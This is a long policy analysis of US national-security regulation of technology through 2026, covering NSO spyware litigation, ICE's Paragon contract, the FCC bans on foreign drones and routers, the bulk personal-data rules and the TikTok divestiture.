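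A jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages in May 2025. Judge Phyllis Hamilton thought the second figure excessive and, as Kovacs (2025) reports in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, reduced it sharply. She allowed nine times the compensation:

9 × $444,719 ≈ $4.0 million, or about $4.4 million with the compensation added.

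The damages came to roughly $3,200 for each person targeted, though none of the money was for the users themselves. Judge Hamilton's injunction mattered more because it ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp, and NSO had said such an order could put it out of business.

Enforcing the order proved difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, relying on a Meta security engineer who had found 23 new accounts with technical signs that Meta associates with NSO's testing. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how the engineer had found them, because NSO could use the explanation to hide better. On October 16 Hamilton refused the request for lack of "clear and convincing evidence" (Smalley 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). She wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" in limiting its evidence. Apple had dropped its own suit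 against NSO in 2024 because disclosure carried the same danger. Security agencies often cite the need to protect their methods as a reason to avoid courts, and both companies faced the same problem.

Victims who sue on their own behalf have done worse. Journalists at El Faro, a Salvadoran news organisation, sued NSO over Pegasus attacks on their phones. A federal court dismissed the case, an appeals court revived it, and the lower court dismissed it again on September 30, 2026. The journalists' lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute said they will appeal in a statement titled *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

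Still, the public learned more from WhatsApp's case than from the official measures. A court exhibit gave a country-by-country count of 1,223 of the people targeted, including 456 in Mexico, and NSO's executives had to testify about how their product worked. NSO's placement on the Entity List took effect much faster and probably cost the company more, but it revealed very little about who had been hacked, or by whom.

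### The position in late 2026

The American measures have since weakened, though the government has not openly repealed them. On December 30, 2025, the Treasury lifted sanctions on three of the seven people tied to Intellexa, but not on its founder, Tal Dilian. Bloomberg Law's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on 'Predator' Spyware* (2025) describes this as a partial reversal of the first American sanctions over spyware misuse. According to a Reuters report reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the Treasury said that the three had petitioned for removal and shown that they were separating themselves from the consortium. That would be a reasonable ground for removal, since sanctions are meant to change behaviour, but the Treasury's explanation gives outsiders no way to check it.

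A group of American investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds took control of NSO in October 2025, and the next month the company made David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, its chairman. Globes' *NSO appoints ex-US Ambassador David Friedman as chair* reports that Friedman and the investors intended to get NSO off the Entity List so that it could buy American technology and sell more easily to federal agencies. American ownership does not by itself address Commerce's reason for listing NSO, and heise online's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group* reports that Israel's defence ministry still supervises the company. SC Media's *US investment firm acquires NSO Group* quotes John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, who questioned whether the new owner could be trusted to oversee a company with a record of acting against American interests.

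In October 2026, weeks before Serbia's parliamentary elections, researchers found that Pegasus was still being used to target the phones of prominent critics there. The confirmed and suspected spyware targets included a university rector who supported anti-government protests and a prosecutor who had investigated a Trump-linked property development (Otto, 2026, *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*).

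Meanwhile, the US government has become more open about buying spyware. In September 2024, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract for Graphite, a phone-hacking tool made by Paragon, another company founded in Israel. The Biden administration stopped work on the contract in October, and the Trump administration restarted it in August 2025. On April 1, 2026, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, wrote to members of Congress that he had approved an unnamed tool for use against fentanyl traffickers who rely on encrypted messages. CyberScoop identifies the tool as Paragon's.

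In the letter, ICE (2026) cites Executive Order 14093 and promises to comply with all its requirements, so the order evidently still applied. But Lyons, the head of ICE, also wrote that he had personally certified the tool as safe under the order. He is not one of the six officials who can do that, and the secretary of homeland security, who is, cannot delegate the job. Either the secretary also certified the tool, which Lyons did not mention, or ICE skipped one of the order's main safeguards.

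It is also unclear whether Graphite should pass the test at all. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, wrote to ICE in July 2026 that Graphite users had targeted more than 90 journalists and members of civil society in various countries. Under the order, such targeting counts against a product. LAist reports that Paragon, the vendor, ended its contract with Italian government agencies in 2025, and the order allows credit for that. ICE could make a respectable argument from these facts, but it has not published one. Peters's staff asked for a briefing in December 2025 and again in January 2026, and had received no substantive answer by late July.

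### When the regulator is also a customer

All six officials who can certify spyware under the order run departments or agencies that might want to use it. The secretaries of state and commerce, whose departments imposed the visa bans and the trade listings, are not among them. This is a serious conflict of interest, because an official deciding whether a hacking tool is too dangerous to buy may also oversee the investigators asking for it. The evidence goes into a classified assessment.

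Involving customers still makes sense. Intelligence agencies are best placed to know whether a foreign service has secret influence over a vendor, and they have to test a product to learn what it does. A large buyer can also influence vendors in ways a regulator can't. Paragon marketed itself as the ethical alternative to NSO partly because it wanted American contracts, and the executive order rewards vendors that cut off abusive clients. If the US government bought no spyware, those vendors would have less reason to meet its standards.

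But this influence works only if the government is willing to give up the tool. The decision to restart ICE's contract, and the silence afterwards, suggest it may not be when an agency wants the tool badly enough. Demand is also growing. On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum creating a programme under which private companies could spy on or sabotage certain foreign cybercriminals with the government's permission. *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (Larson, 2026) found it thin on details. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Chertoff, 2026) describes the questions it raises for participating companies as novel. If the programme grows, the government will depend more on the kind of firm it has been trying to discipline.

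The FTC had no conflict of interest in the SpyFone case because it had no use for stalkerware. The NSA may have one when it assesses AI models, since it wants to use some of them. For spyware, a modest remedy would be to require a second certification from an official whose agency does not buy hacking tools, and to give Congress the reasons for certification, in secret if necessary.

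## Drones and home routers: from safety rules to bans on foreign-made products

A small drone is an aircraft, a camera and a radio. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the aircraft, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves the radio, mainly to prevent interference with other devices. No agency took firm responsibility for the camera. Security agencies became involved later, and in December 2025 the FCC used its radio approval process to ban nearly all new foreign models, based on those agencies' findings. Three months later, the government did the same for home routers.

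### Registration, flight rules and privacy

In December 2015 the FAA told owners to register any drone weighing more than about 250 grams. John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued, and in May 2017 an appeals court ruled that Congress had forbidden the FAA to make such rules for model aircraft. Congress restored registration that December in the annual defence act.

The small-drone rule of 2016 opened commercial drone flying to anyone who passes a written test. The drone must weigh less than 55 pounds (25 kg) and generally stay below 400 feet and within sight. A later rule, Remote ID, requires most drones to broadcast their identity, their position, and the position of the pilot or take-off point. Police and security agencies wanted this information, but the FAA wrote the rule and enforces it.

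The FAA declined to write privacy rules. Instead, a Commerce Department office brought companies and advocacy groups together, and in May 2016 most of them agreed on voluntary practices. These called for drone operators to, when practical, warn people before filming them, and also to avoid places where people expect privacy and delete personal data they no longer need. The FTC could have treated breaking a public promise to follow the practices as deception. That October, FTC staff showed that they could intercept video from three off-the-shelf drones because the makers had not encrypted it.

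### The Army's order and the purchasing bans

DJI, a company in Shenzhen, makes most of the drones that Americans fly. On August 2, 2017, the US Army ordered its units to stop using DJI products, uninstall the company's apps and take out the batteries and storage cards. The Army cited "cyber vulnerabilities" and relied partly on a classified study by one of its laboratories.

Congress turned this caution into law. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026), provisions in the defence acts for fiscal 2020, 2023 and 2024 bar the Pentagon from buying or operating drones made in certain countries or by companies based there. The 2024 provisions also covered civilian agencies. The Interior Department had already grounded about 800 drones in January 2020, allowing flights only in emergencies such as wildfires.

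A purchasing ban is an easy first step for a government because it covers only the government's own supplies. The government does not have to prove anything about the product to the public, and private buyers can ignore the decision. To tell its units what they could buy under the ban, the Pentagon set up the Blue UAS (uncrewed aircraft system) list of drones that had passed checks on their parts, software and security. In 2026 the list also became one of the ways to get a foreign drone into ordinary shops.

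In 2018 Congress also let the Justice and Homeland Security Departments jam or shoot down threatening drones, and the defence act for fiscal 2026 gave state and local police similar powers. In July 2026 the FCC waived its approval rules so that companies could sell authorised counter-drone equipment to police and prisons sooner, as sUAS News' *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act* (2026) describes.

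In December 2020 the Commerce Department put DJI on the Entity List, accusing it of enabling abusive surveillance in China. In October 2022 the Pentagon added it to a list of Chinese military companies. The second list stops the Defense Department from contracting with DJI, and a wider ban on buying its products through third parties takes effect in 2027 (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*). Neither list stopped Americans from buying DJI drones.

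### How a radio approval can close a market

The FCC's approval system could keep DJI out of the shops. Suppose the company finishes a new model in 2026:

1. The drone and its controller communicate by radio, so DJI needs FCC approval before anyone can import, advertise or sell them.
2. A laboratory tests the radio, and a private certification body reviews the results on the FCC's behalf.
3. DJI must also certify that the product is not on the Covered List.
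4. If the product is on the list, it cannot get approval, however well the radio works.
5. Without approval, nobody can legally import the model for sale.

The FCC adopted the rule behind the third and fourth steps in November 2022. The rule did not affect existing approvals, but a listed maker still has trouble keeping old models on sale. Inman, Roberson and colleagues (2025) point out in *FCC Adds All Foreign-Made Drones and Critical Components to the Covered List* that even minor changes to a product often need a new approval. A maker that has to replace a discontinued chip may therefore be unable to sell the revised version.

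The FCC keeps the Covered List, but security agencies or Congress decide what goes on it. Under a 2019 law, once they find that equipment poses an "unacceptable risk" to national security, the FCC must add it. The FCC still tests radios for interference, but a security agency can also block a product for reasons unrelated to radio.

This power covers far more than telephones and network equipment, because most electronic devices need FCC approval before they can go on sale. It is also quick to use, whereas the Commerce Department had to write a regulation to restrict Chinese technology in connected cars. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) describes the government as now using the Covered List instead of the Commerce Department's powers for some risks.

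### The default-ban deadline

Some members of Congress had tried to add DJI to the Covered List directly. They settled for section 1709 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which President Biden signed on December 23, 2024. The section gave the government one year to decide whether equipment from DJI and a smaller Chinese rival, Autel, posed an unacceptable risk. The FCC had to list the equipment if a security agency found that it did, or if no agency made a finding in time.

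Ordinarily, a product stays on sale until an agency acts against it. Section 1709 reversed this, so that DJI would lose access to the market if no agency reviewed its products by the deadline. It did not assign the review to a particular agency, so none would be clearly at fault for missing the deadline. DJI spent much of 2025 asking the agencies to examine its products.

The argument for such a deadline is that officials had been warning about DJI for seven years without reaching a formal conclusion, and a default forces them to decide. But it also gives an agency that distrusts the company no reason to do the work, and it penalizes the company for the agency's delay.

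On December 21, 2025, two days before the deadline that would have triggered the default, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a finding that covered DJI and Autel, as well as every drone made outside the United States.

### Every foreign drone

The FCC concluded that the law required it to act, and it updated the Covered List the next day without asking for comments. It published the finding with its notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025). The new entry covered all foreign-made drones and their "critical components", including motors, batteries, cameras, flight controllers and related software. For DJI and Autel, it also covered other communications and video equipment, so DJI's new handheld cameras could not get approval either.

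Lawyers had expected action against certain companies, but Hogan Lovells called the result much broader. Pillsbury noted that it applied even to drones that American-owned businesses made abroad. The government did not name the agencies in the group, according to *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action* (2025).

The exemptions started within weeks. On January 7, 2026, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told the FCC that two groups of drones did not pose unacceptable risks for the time being: those on the Blue UAS list, and those made in the United States with American parts making up more than 65% of component costs. In June the Pentagon exempted toy drones. The January exemptions were extended on July 21 and now run until January 1, 2028 (FCC, 2026). They exclude DJI and Autel equipment.

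Other foreign makers can apply to the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval. By July 21, fifteen companies, including firms from Norway, Switzerland and Hungary, had obtained one for drones or drone parts. An approval lasts as long as the company's products pass updated checks and the company follows the plan in its application for moving production to the United States.

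The condition about American production makes more sense if the worry is that the United States could not build enough drones in a war, which the group of agencies did give as a reason. It makes less sense as protection against leaked video, because a maker's delay in building an American factory does not make its drones more likely to leak. The Clinton administration made a similar bargain in 1996, when it let companies export stronger encryption if they followed approved business plans for key recovery.

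### The evidence about stolen data

The published finding contains little evidence that drones have sent Americans' data to a foreign government. It mentions drone warfare in Ukraine and Gaza, smuggling by drug cartels, and the crowds expected at the World Cup and the Olympics. On data, it relies on earlier federal security guidance and on the argument that "certain legal regimes in foreign countries" can compel companies to hand over images and locations or to change a drone's behaviour through an update. It does not analyse any particular DJI product.

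Earlier public evidence about DJI is mixed. In August 2017 a federal immigration office in Los Angeles wrote in a memo that DJI was probably passing data about American infrastructure and police work to China. The memo relied heavily on a source in the drone industry, and DJI called the allegations false. Later that year a security researcher found that DJI had left keys to its cloud storage in public code, exposing customers' flight logs and identity documents. This was seriously careless, but it did not show that DJI was working for the Chinese government.

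In 2020 the French security firm Synacktiv found that DJI's Android app could install software without going through Google's app store, which would have let DJI change what the app did on a customer's phone. But a Pentagon analysis that became public in 2021 found no malicious code in two models built for government customers and recommended them for government use. The Pentagon soon said that it had not authorised the report's release and still considered DJI a threat.

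The public record shows that DJI could misuse its access and has handled customers' data badly, but not that it has passed the data to the Chinese government. Classified evidence may show more. The legal argument is reasonable for sensitive sites. A company in Shenzhen could hardly refuse an order from Chinese intelligence, and a military base should not wait for proof. But the argument is a weak reason to ban drones made in other countries, such as a Norwegian one that inspects storage tanks.

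The finding justifies the wider ban mostly on industrial grounds. According to the finding, building a strong American drone industry requires the country to "cease the importation of all new foreign-manufactured" drones and critical components. Eichensehr and Hwang's term "national security creep" fits, because the finding combines an argument about who makes drones with an argument about spying. It gives no separate reason for each part of the ban, so a critic cannot tell which products would be banned on the spying argument alone.

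### DJI's case against the Pentagon

DJI sued in October 2024 over its inclusion on the list of Chinese military companies. Xiaomi had won an injunction against a similar listing, but DJI lost in the lower court in September 2025. The judge rejected several of the Pentagon's arguments but accepted that DJI contributed to China's defence industry, partly because its technology has military uses.

On August 14, 2026, an appeals court ordered the lower court to reconsider. It found "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's belief that DJI contributes to the Chinese defence industry, and held that the lower court judge should not have relied only on the unclassified record. DJI called the ruling an important procedural victory, according to *DJI wins key procedural victory in lawsuit over inclusion on Pentagon blacklist* (Fan, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

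DJI has won closer scrutiny of the evidence against it, but this may not improve its chances. Tom's Hardware reports in *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* that a judge will now examine the classified evidence for the first time, and that DJI stays on the list in the meantime. If that evidence is strong, the company could lose again without the public learning why. Even a complete victory would not let DJI sell new drones in American shops again, because the Covered List rests on a separate finding.

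### Drones people already own

When it listed foreign drones, the FCC (2025) promised to act "without disrupting ongoing use of previously authorized drones". Owners can still fly their drones under the FAA's rules, and the FCC has proposed nothing that would change this. Shops could also keep selling models that already had approval, but their permission to do so became less certain in 2026.

In October 2025, the FCC created a procedure for banning further imports and sales of a product while leaving its old approval in place, so that owners may keep using it. The FCC first used this power on June 26, 2026, against older equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. DroneXL (2026) pointed out that the order did not affect drones but that the same procedure could end sales of every approved DJI model.

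In July the FCC proposed to use it against nine companies, several of which it suspected of selling DJI products under their own brands (Moon, 2026, *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands*). In August the FCC proposed to add Anzu Robotics, an American company whose drones are made in Malaysia. According to the FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology (2026), public reports suggested that Anzu's manufacturer used DJI technology under licence. Anzu had answered the FCC's questions in a confidential filing.

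A broader proposal came on July 21. In *Seeking Comment on Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing* (2026), the FCC asked whether to stop sales of approved foreign drones with certain capabilities. The main ones are:

| "Military-grade" feature | The FCC's concern | An ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 55 pounds or more | Heavy weapons or sensors | Crop spraying and cargo |
| Ability to spray pesticides | Chemical or biological attack | Farming |
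| Thermal camera | Covert surveillance at night | Finding missing people |
| Laser mapping | Reconnaissance and navigation without GPS | Surveying |
| Docking station | Continuous surveillance | Routine inspections |
| Flying in coordinated groups | Overwhelming air defences | Light shows |

Two of these categories come from FAA safety rules. The FAA used 55 pounds as the upper limit for its small-drone rule, and its aerial spraying rules use the term "economic poison" for pesticides. The FCC treated both categories as signs of military use. The new ban would not apply to drones exempted from the Covered List, and sellers would have 180 days to stop selling the rest.

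The FCC tentatively concluded that the economic effects would be small, since most hobbyists do not fly such drones and American makers are stronger in this part of the market. It also credited the earlier listing with helping domestic drone makers raise billions of dollars. These points are fair, but they do little to show what a sheriff or farmer would pay for a replacement. TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it* reports objections from both groups, and even Skydio, DJI's main American rival, did not fully endorse the plan. People who dislike a rule are more likely to comment on it, so the percentage does not measure public opinion. Objections continued on December 1, when Timm (2026) complained in *The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban* that "everyday drones" had ended up on an FCC "hit list".

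Florida had already stopped its police and fire departments from flying Chinese drones in 2023. It later set aside $25 million for replacements, but departments said this was far too little. Some also complained that the approved American models were less reliable.

The FAA still decides who may fly, how high and where, but the privacy problem has changed little since 2016. The federal privacy practices for drones are still voluntary, and the Covered List does not apply to a neighbour who films someone's bedroom with an American-made drone.

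### Foreign-made home routers

A router connects a home's devices to the internet, so anyone who controls it can spy on the household's traffic or use the connection to attack others. On March 23, 2026, the FCC put foreign-made consumer routers on the Covered List, three days after another White House group found they posed an unacceptable risk. The group cited dependence on foreign supplies and a series of Chinese hacking campaigns, including Volt Typhoon, which had broken into American infrastructure.

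The ban covered almost the whole market because nearly all consumer routers are made abroad (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers*, 2026). The FCC also counts design and development as part of production, so a router assembled in Texas can count as foreign if engineers designed it abroad (Fenwick, *FCC Bans New Consumer-Grade Routers Made Outside the United States*). In July, Hively could not name one wholly domestic router (*There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made*, 2026).

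The ban's effect therefore depends heavily on who gets an exception. By July 21, 2026, fourteen router makers had conditional approvals, including Netgear, Amazon's eero and Nokia. *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that ASUS of Taiwan got one in September that lasts until March 2028, but that TP-Link, a popular brand with Chinese origins, still had none. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) observes that these bans apply to every country on paper but that most people understand them as aimed at China. Officials can achieve much the same result as a rule naming China or TP-Link by choosing which companies to approve.

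The Volt Typhoon hacks are weak evidence for a ban based on where routers are made. When the Justice Department disrupted the hackers' network of hijacked routers in January 2024, it said that most of the routers were old models from Cisco and Netgear, both American brands. The hackers got in because the makers had stopped issuing security updates for those models, which can also happen to a router of any brand bought in 2026. Blocking new foreign models also doesn't secure the old routers still in people's homes.

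The listing initially threatened to block security updates for routers already approved, because FCC rules restrict changes to listed equipment, including software changes. The commission had to issue a waiver so that makers could keep sending the updates. The waiver was initially set to last until at least March 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *FCC Expands Covered List to Include Foreign-Manufactured Consumer Routers*. The FCC later also allowed AT&T, and then members of two cable industry associations, to modify foreign-made routers.

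Ten years earlier, in 2016, the FTC had dealt with the same underlying problem when it settled a case against ASUS, whose routers came with "admin" as both the username and the password. Hackers had used flaws in the routers to reach more than 12,900 customers' storage devices. The order required ASUS to run a security programme, with independent audits for twenty years, and to tell customers about updates. Because the order applied to one company and came after the damage, it could not have protected the country from a hostile manufacturer, but it did require ASUS to fix the fault that had let the hackers in.

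In July 2026 the FCC extended the Covered List to foreign-made power inverters, which connect solar panels to the electricity grid, and to advanced mobile robots. Within about a month, the Pentagon narrowed the definition of inverters.

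## Personal data and apps: consumer privacy treated as a foreign threat

The FCC restricted foreign drones and routers partly because they could send Americans' data abroad, but much of that data was already for sale. Phone apps record where people go and what they do, and companies called data brokers buy and resell the records. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought information on nearly 30,000 American service members from US brokers, including home addresses and health conditions. They paid 12 to 32 cents a record and broke no law, according to *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026).

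### How the FTC policed apps and brokers

The FTC dealt with this trade under its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. A company deceives its app's users if it promises to keep their data private and then sells it. Selling the data can also be unfair, because someone who lets a weather app use their location has no practical way to keep a broker from selling the record of their visit to an abortion clinic.

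In August 2022 the FTC sued the data broker Kochava, whose data let buyers follow individual phones to sensitive places. Kochava fought the case. In 2024 the agency announced settlements with four other location data brokers: X-Mode, InMarket, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. Most of the orders barred the company from selling records of visits to places such as clinics and churches.

Some of the FTC's cases involved China. Just Security's *The FTC’s Concerning Inaction on a New Data Protection Law* describes a 2018 case against BLU, which sold cheap phones with software that let a Chinese company collect detailed information about their owners. In 2023 the FTC acted against Premom, a fertility app that had shared health data with analytics firms in China. Both were ordinary consumer cases, because the companies had misled their customers regardless of where the data went.

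Each FTC order binds only one company, as in the ASUS router case, and a company that gets valid consent can often keep selling data. The United States has separate privacy laws for children, credit reports, banks and medical providers, but no general one. Congress came closest to passing one in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Legislators disagreed about whether a federal law should override stronger state laws, especially California's, and about when individuals could sue.

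### Grindr

The foreign investment committee, CFIUS, could act on data without a privacy law. The Chinese games company Kunlun bought a majority of the American dating app Grindr in 2016 and the rest in 2018, without submitting either purchase to the committee. Grindr held data on its users' sexual orientation, location and private messages, and sometimes their HIV status. Reuters later reported that Kunlun had given engineers in Beijing access to this information. In 2019 Kunlun agreed to sell Grindr after the committee intervened, for reasons the committee never published. A group of US-based investors bought the app in 2020 for about $600 million.

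The sale protected users from one owner but did not restrict the app's other uses of their data. In 2018 researchers had found Grindr sending users' HIV status to two American software companies, which it stopped doing after a public outcry. It had also passed users' locations to advertising networks, where brokers could collect and resell them. In 2021 a Catholic news site used commercially available data to identify a senior American priest as a Grindr user, and the priest resigned. Norway, which has a general privacy law, fined Grindr about €6.5 million that year for sharing data with advertisers without valid consent.

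### Kaspersky and connected cars

CFIUS can review only investments. A 2019 executive order gave the Commerce Department broader power to block dealings in information technology from rival states. The first product Commerce banned under the order was antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, in June 2024.

Antivirus software reads almost every file on a computer and updates itself constantly. Commerce argued that the Russian government could force Kaspersky to misuse this access, which Kaspersky denied. The company had to stop new American sales on July 20 and updates on September 29. Customers could legally keep using the software, but without updates it would soon miss new threats.

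Kaspersky moved its American customers, about a million people, to UltraAV, a US product. It had emailed them about the change, but many were surprised in September to find that UltraAV had replaced their Kaspersky software. The ban removed a plausible foreign risk but left those customers with a program they had not chosen, which had the same deep access to their computers.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule on connected cars, which carry cameras, microphones and a permanent internet link. It bars Chinese and Russian software for connectivity and automated driving starting with model year 2027, and connectivity hardware from those countries starting with model year 2030. The same week, the FTC announced a case against General Motors, which had recorded drivers' locations as often as every three seconds and sold data that insurers used to set prices. The settlement barred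 GM from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. Commerce's rule would not have affected GM's data sales, because it concerns who makes the technology.

Licata calculates that Commerce took only these two actions in seven years, and partly blames the department's other role of promoting American industry. He helped run the Justice Department programme that he thinks does the job better, so he is not neutral about which department should have the power.

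### The Justice Department's bulk data rule

That programme regulates the data itself, regardless of who owns the app or makes the device. It rests on an executive order that President Biden signed in February 2024. The Department of Justice's rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), took effect on April 8, 2025, except for some compliance duties, the last of which took effect on October 6. The department described the restrictions as "effectively export controls" in its announcement, *Justice Department Implements Critical National Security Program to Protect Americans’ Sensitive Data* (2025).

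The rule covers dealings with China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers companies based there, foreign companies at least half owned by those governments or companies, and people who live there or work for them. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks*, the following amounts count as "bulk":

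| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Related biological data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Face images, voice prints and other biometrics | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
| Certain identifiers, such as Social Security numbers | 100,000 people |

A file that mixes several types of data is covered once it meets the lowest threshold among them. The rule has no minimum for location data from listed government sites, or for sensitive data that the seller markets as being about current or recent government staff, including soldiers.

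People can be identified from location data even after their names are removed. In 2019 *The New York Times* obtained a supposedly anonymous file of more than 50 billion locations from 12 million Americans' phones. Its reporters used the file to track a Secret Service agent closely enough to work out where the president had been.

The rule forbids data brokerage with covered buyers, and any deal that gives them access to bulk genetic or related biological data or to samples that would yield it. It allows employment, supplier and some investment deals under security conditions. For example, an American hospital could hire a software contractor in China if encryption and access controls kept patients' records out of the contractor's reach. The rule exempts ordinary banking, telecommunications, many clinical trials and the US government's own activities.

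### One file, four buyers

Suppose a broker in Texas has bought the location histories of 5,000 American phones from app makers, and an American insurer wants to buy them. The Justice Department's rule does not apply to this sale. The broker needs no federal licence and does not have to tell the phones' owners. The FTC might sue later if the owners never agreed to the sale.

Now suppose the buyer is an advertising company in Shanghai. The file covers more than 1,000 devices, so the sale is illegal unless the Justice Department licenses it. Splitting the file doesn't help, because the rule adds up sales to the same buyer over twelve months. If the broker sells data on 800 phones in March and on another 300 in June, the total is

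800 + 300 = 1,100 phones,

and the June sale breaks the rule. A German buyer could have the whole file, but only under a contract that forbids passing it on to a covered country or company.

The broker also has to comply with the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which Congress passed in April 2024 and the FTC enforces. This law covers only four countries, China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but is stricter in other ways. It has no minimum quantity, so selling one person's record can be a violation, and it treats a company as foreign-controlled if people or firms from those countries own at least 20% of it.

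| Buyer of the 5,000 histories | Justice Department rule | 2024 data broker law |
|---|---|---|
| American insurer | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| American company, 30% Chinese-owned | Generally does not apply | Forbids the sale |
| German company with no such owners | Requires a ban on resale to covered buyers | Does not apply |
| Shanghai advertising company | Forbids the sale | Forbids the sale |

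The 2024 law has a large gap, however, because it does not cover brokers that collected the data "directly" from people. Many location brokers put their own code inside other companies' apps, and Just Security points out that the FTC has treated this as direct collection when enforcing children's privacy law. If the Texas broker had collected its data that way, it could perhaps sell the file to the company with the 30% Chinese stake without breaking either rule.

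### Enforcement so far

Congress put the FTC, a consumer agency, in charge of enforcing a law with a security purpose. The FTC knows the data trade well, but few of its staff have the clearance to see classified evidence about buyers. To seek fines, it must also refer the case to the Justice Department, which can delay or weaken it. This gives the security side something close to a veto over the FTC's enforcement of the law.

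On February 9, 2026, the FTC sent warning letters to 13 data brokers, its most visible step so far under the law. The FTC (2026) told recipients that it had found them offering data on people's military status and that fines could reach $53,088 per violation, but that the letter was "not intended to suggest" illegal conduct. Just Security's *Before Enforcing the New Foreign Data Law* argues that Congress should repair the law before anyone enforces it, partly because a broker can break it without knowing who ultimately owns the buyer. That objection has some force at a 20% ownership threshold, but it is a weak reason not to act against sales of soldiers' data to obviously Chinese or Russian buyers.

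The Justice Department has apparently done even less. LexBlog had predicted a published enforcement action in 2025, but none had appeared as the year ended. In August 2026 Licata said the programme had "largely remained inert" since the April 2025 guidance. The division responsible for it had lost many staff, and the administration's 2027 budget request included no money for it, although the department had estimated that it would cost only about $15 million a year.

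In the same month, Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz (2026) told companies in *Act before the notice arrives* that enforcement was "active", but the cases they describe are all private lawsuits. Federal wiretap law normally allows a company to intercept a communication if one side consents, unless the company's purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. The plaintiffs say that advertising companies broke the Justice Department's rule by sending web users' data to firms linked to China or another covered country, so consent is no defence. On June 16, 2026, a federal court in Illinois allowed one such case to proceed against the advertising exchange Index Exchange. If this argument succeeds, users will gain a right to sue that the rule's drafters did not give them, but only over data sent to firms linked to covered countries.

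The trade has continued. In March 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, identified 33 brokers that had told California they sold or shared data in 2025 with "foreign actors" linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Some of those deals may have been legal, because the federal rules do not cover every kind of data. In April US Central Command confirmed reports that adversaries had used commercial location data to target or watch American forces in the Persian Gulf.

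### TikTok

TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, had more than 170 million American users by the time Congress acted. President Trump had tried to restrict it in 2020 with emergency powers, but courts blocked the restrictions. The Biden administration then spent two years negotiating a security agreement, but the talks failed.

The TikTok law, passed in the same package as the data broker law, made it illegal to distribute, maintain or update the app in the United States from January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold its American operations. The sale would qualify only if the president determined that it ended Chinese control and any cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or data sharing. The law also lets the president apply the same restrictions to other large apps controlled by foreign adversaries.

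TikTok and some of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech, but found that its purpose of stopping China from collecting users' data did not depend on what people were saying. The government therefore had to meet only an intermediate standard, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

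The court thought the government had a clearly important interest in keeping users' data from China. TikTok could collect locations, private messages and, with permission, a user's whole contact list, including details of people who had never used the app. Chinese law could force ByteDance to hand this data over. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand it because it had better ways to spy. The court answered that Congress could act on a reasonable prediction even if China had not yet used the data.

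The plaintiffs also pointed out that other apps collected just as much data. The court held that the government "need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop". That makes sense as constitutional law, but it means Congress can indefinitely restrict a foreign company's data collection while letting American companies collect the same data.

The government had also said it wanted to stop China from secretly manipulating what users saw. The court did not decide whether that purpose was legitimate, because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. It also relied only on public evidence and did not consider the classified material. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed both choices.

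The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement for about a year while negotiating a sale, which closed on January 22, 2026. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX own a combined 45% of the new American company. ByteDance kept just under 20%, the point at which the law would treat the company as foreign-controlled. The new company licenses ByteDance's algorithm and retrains it on American data, and Oracle checks that the company follows the security terms. The licence looks much like the continuing relationship Congress wanted to end, but the law lets the president judge whether it is one, and Trump approved the deal.

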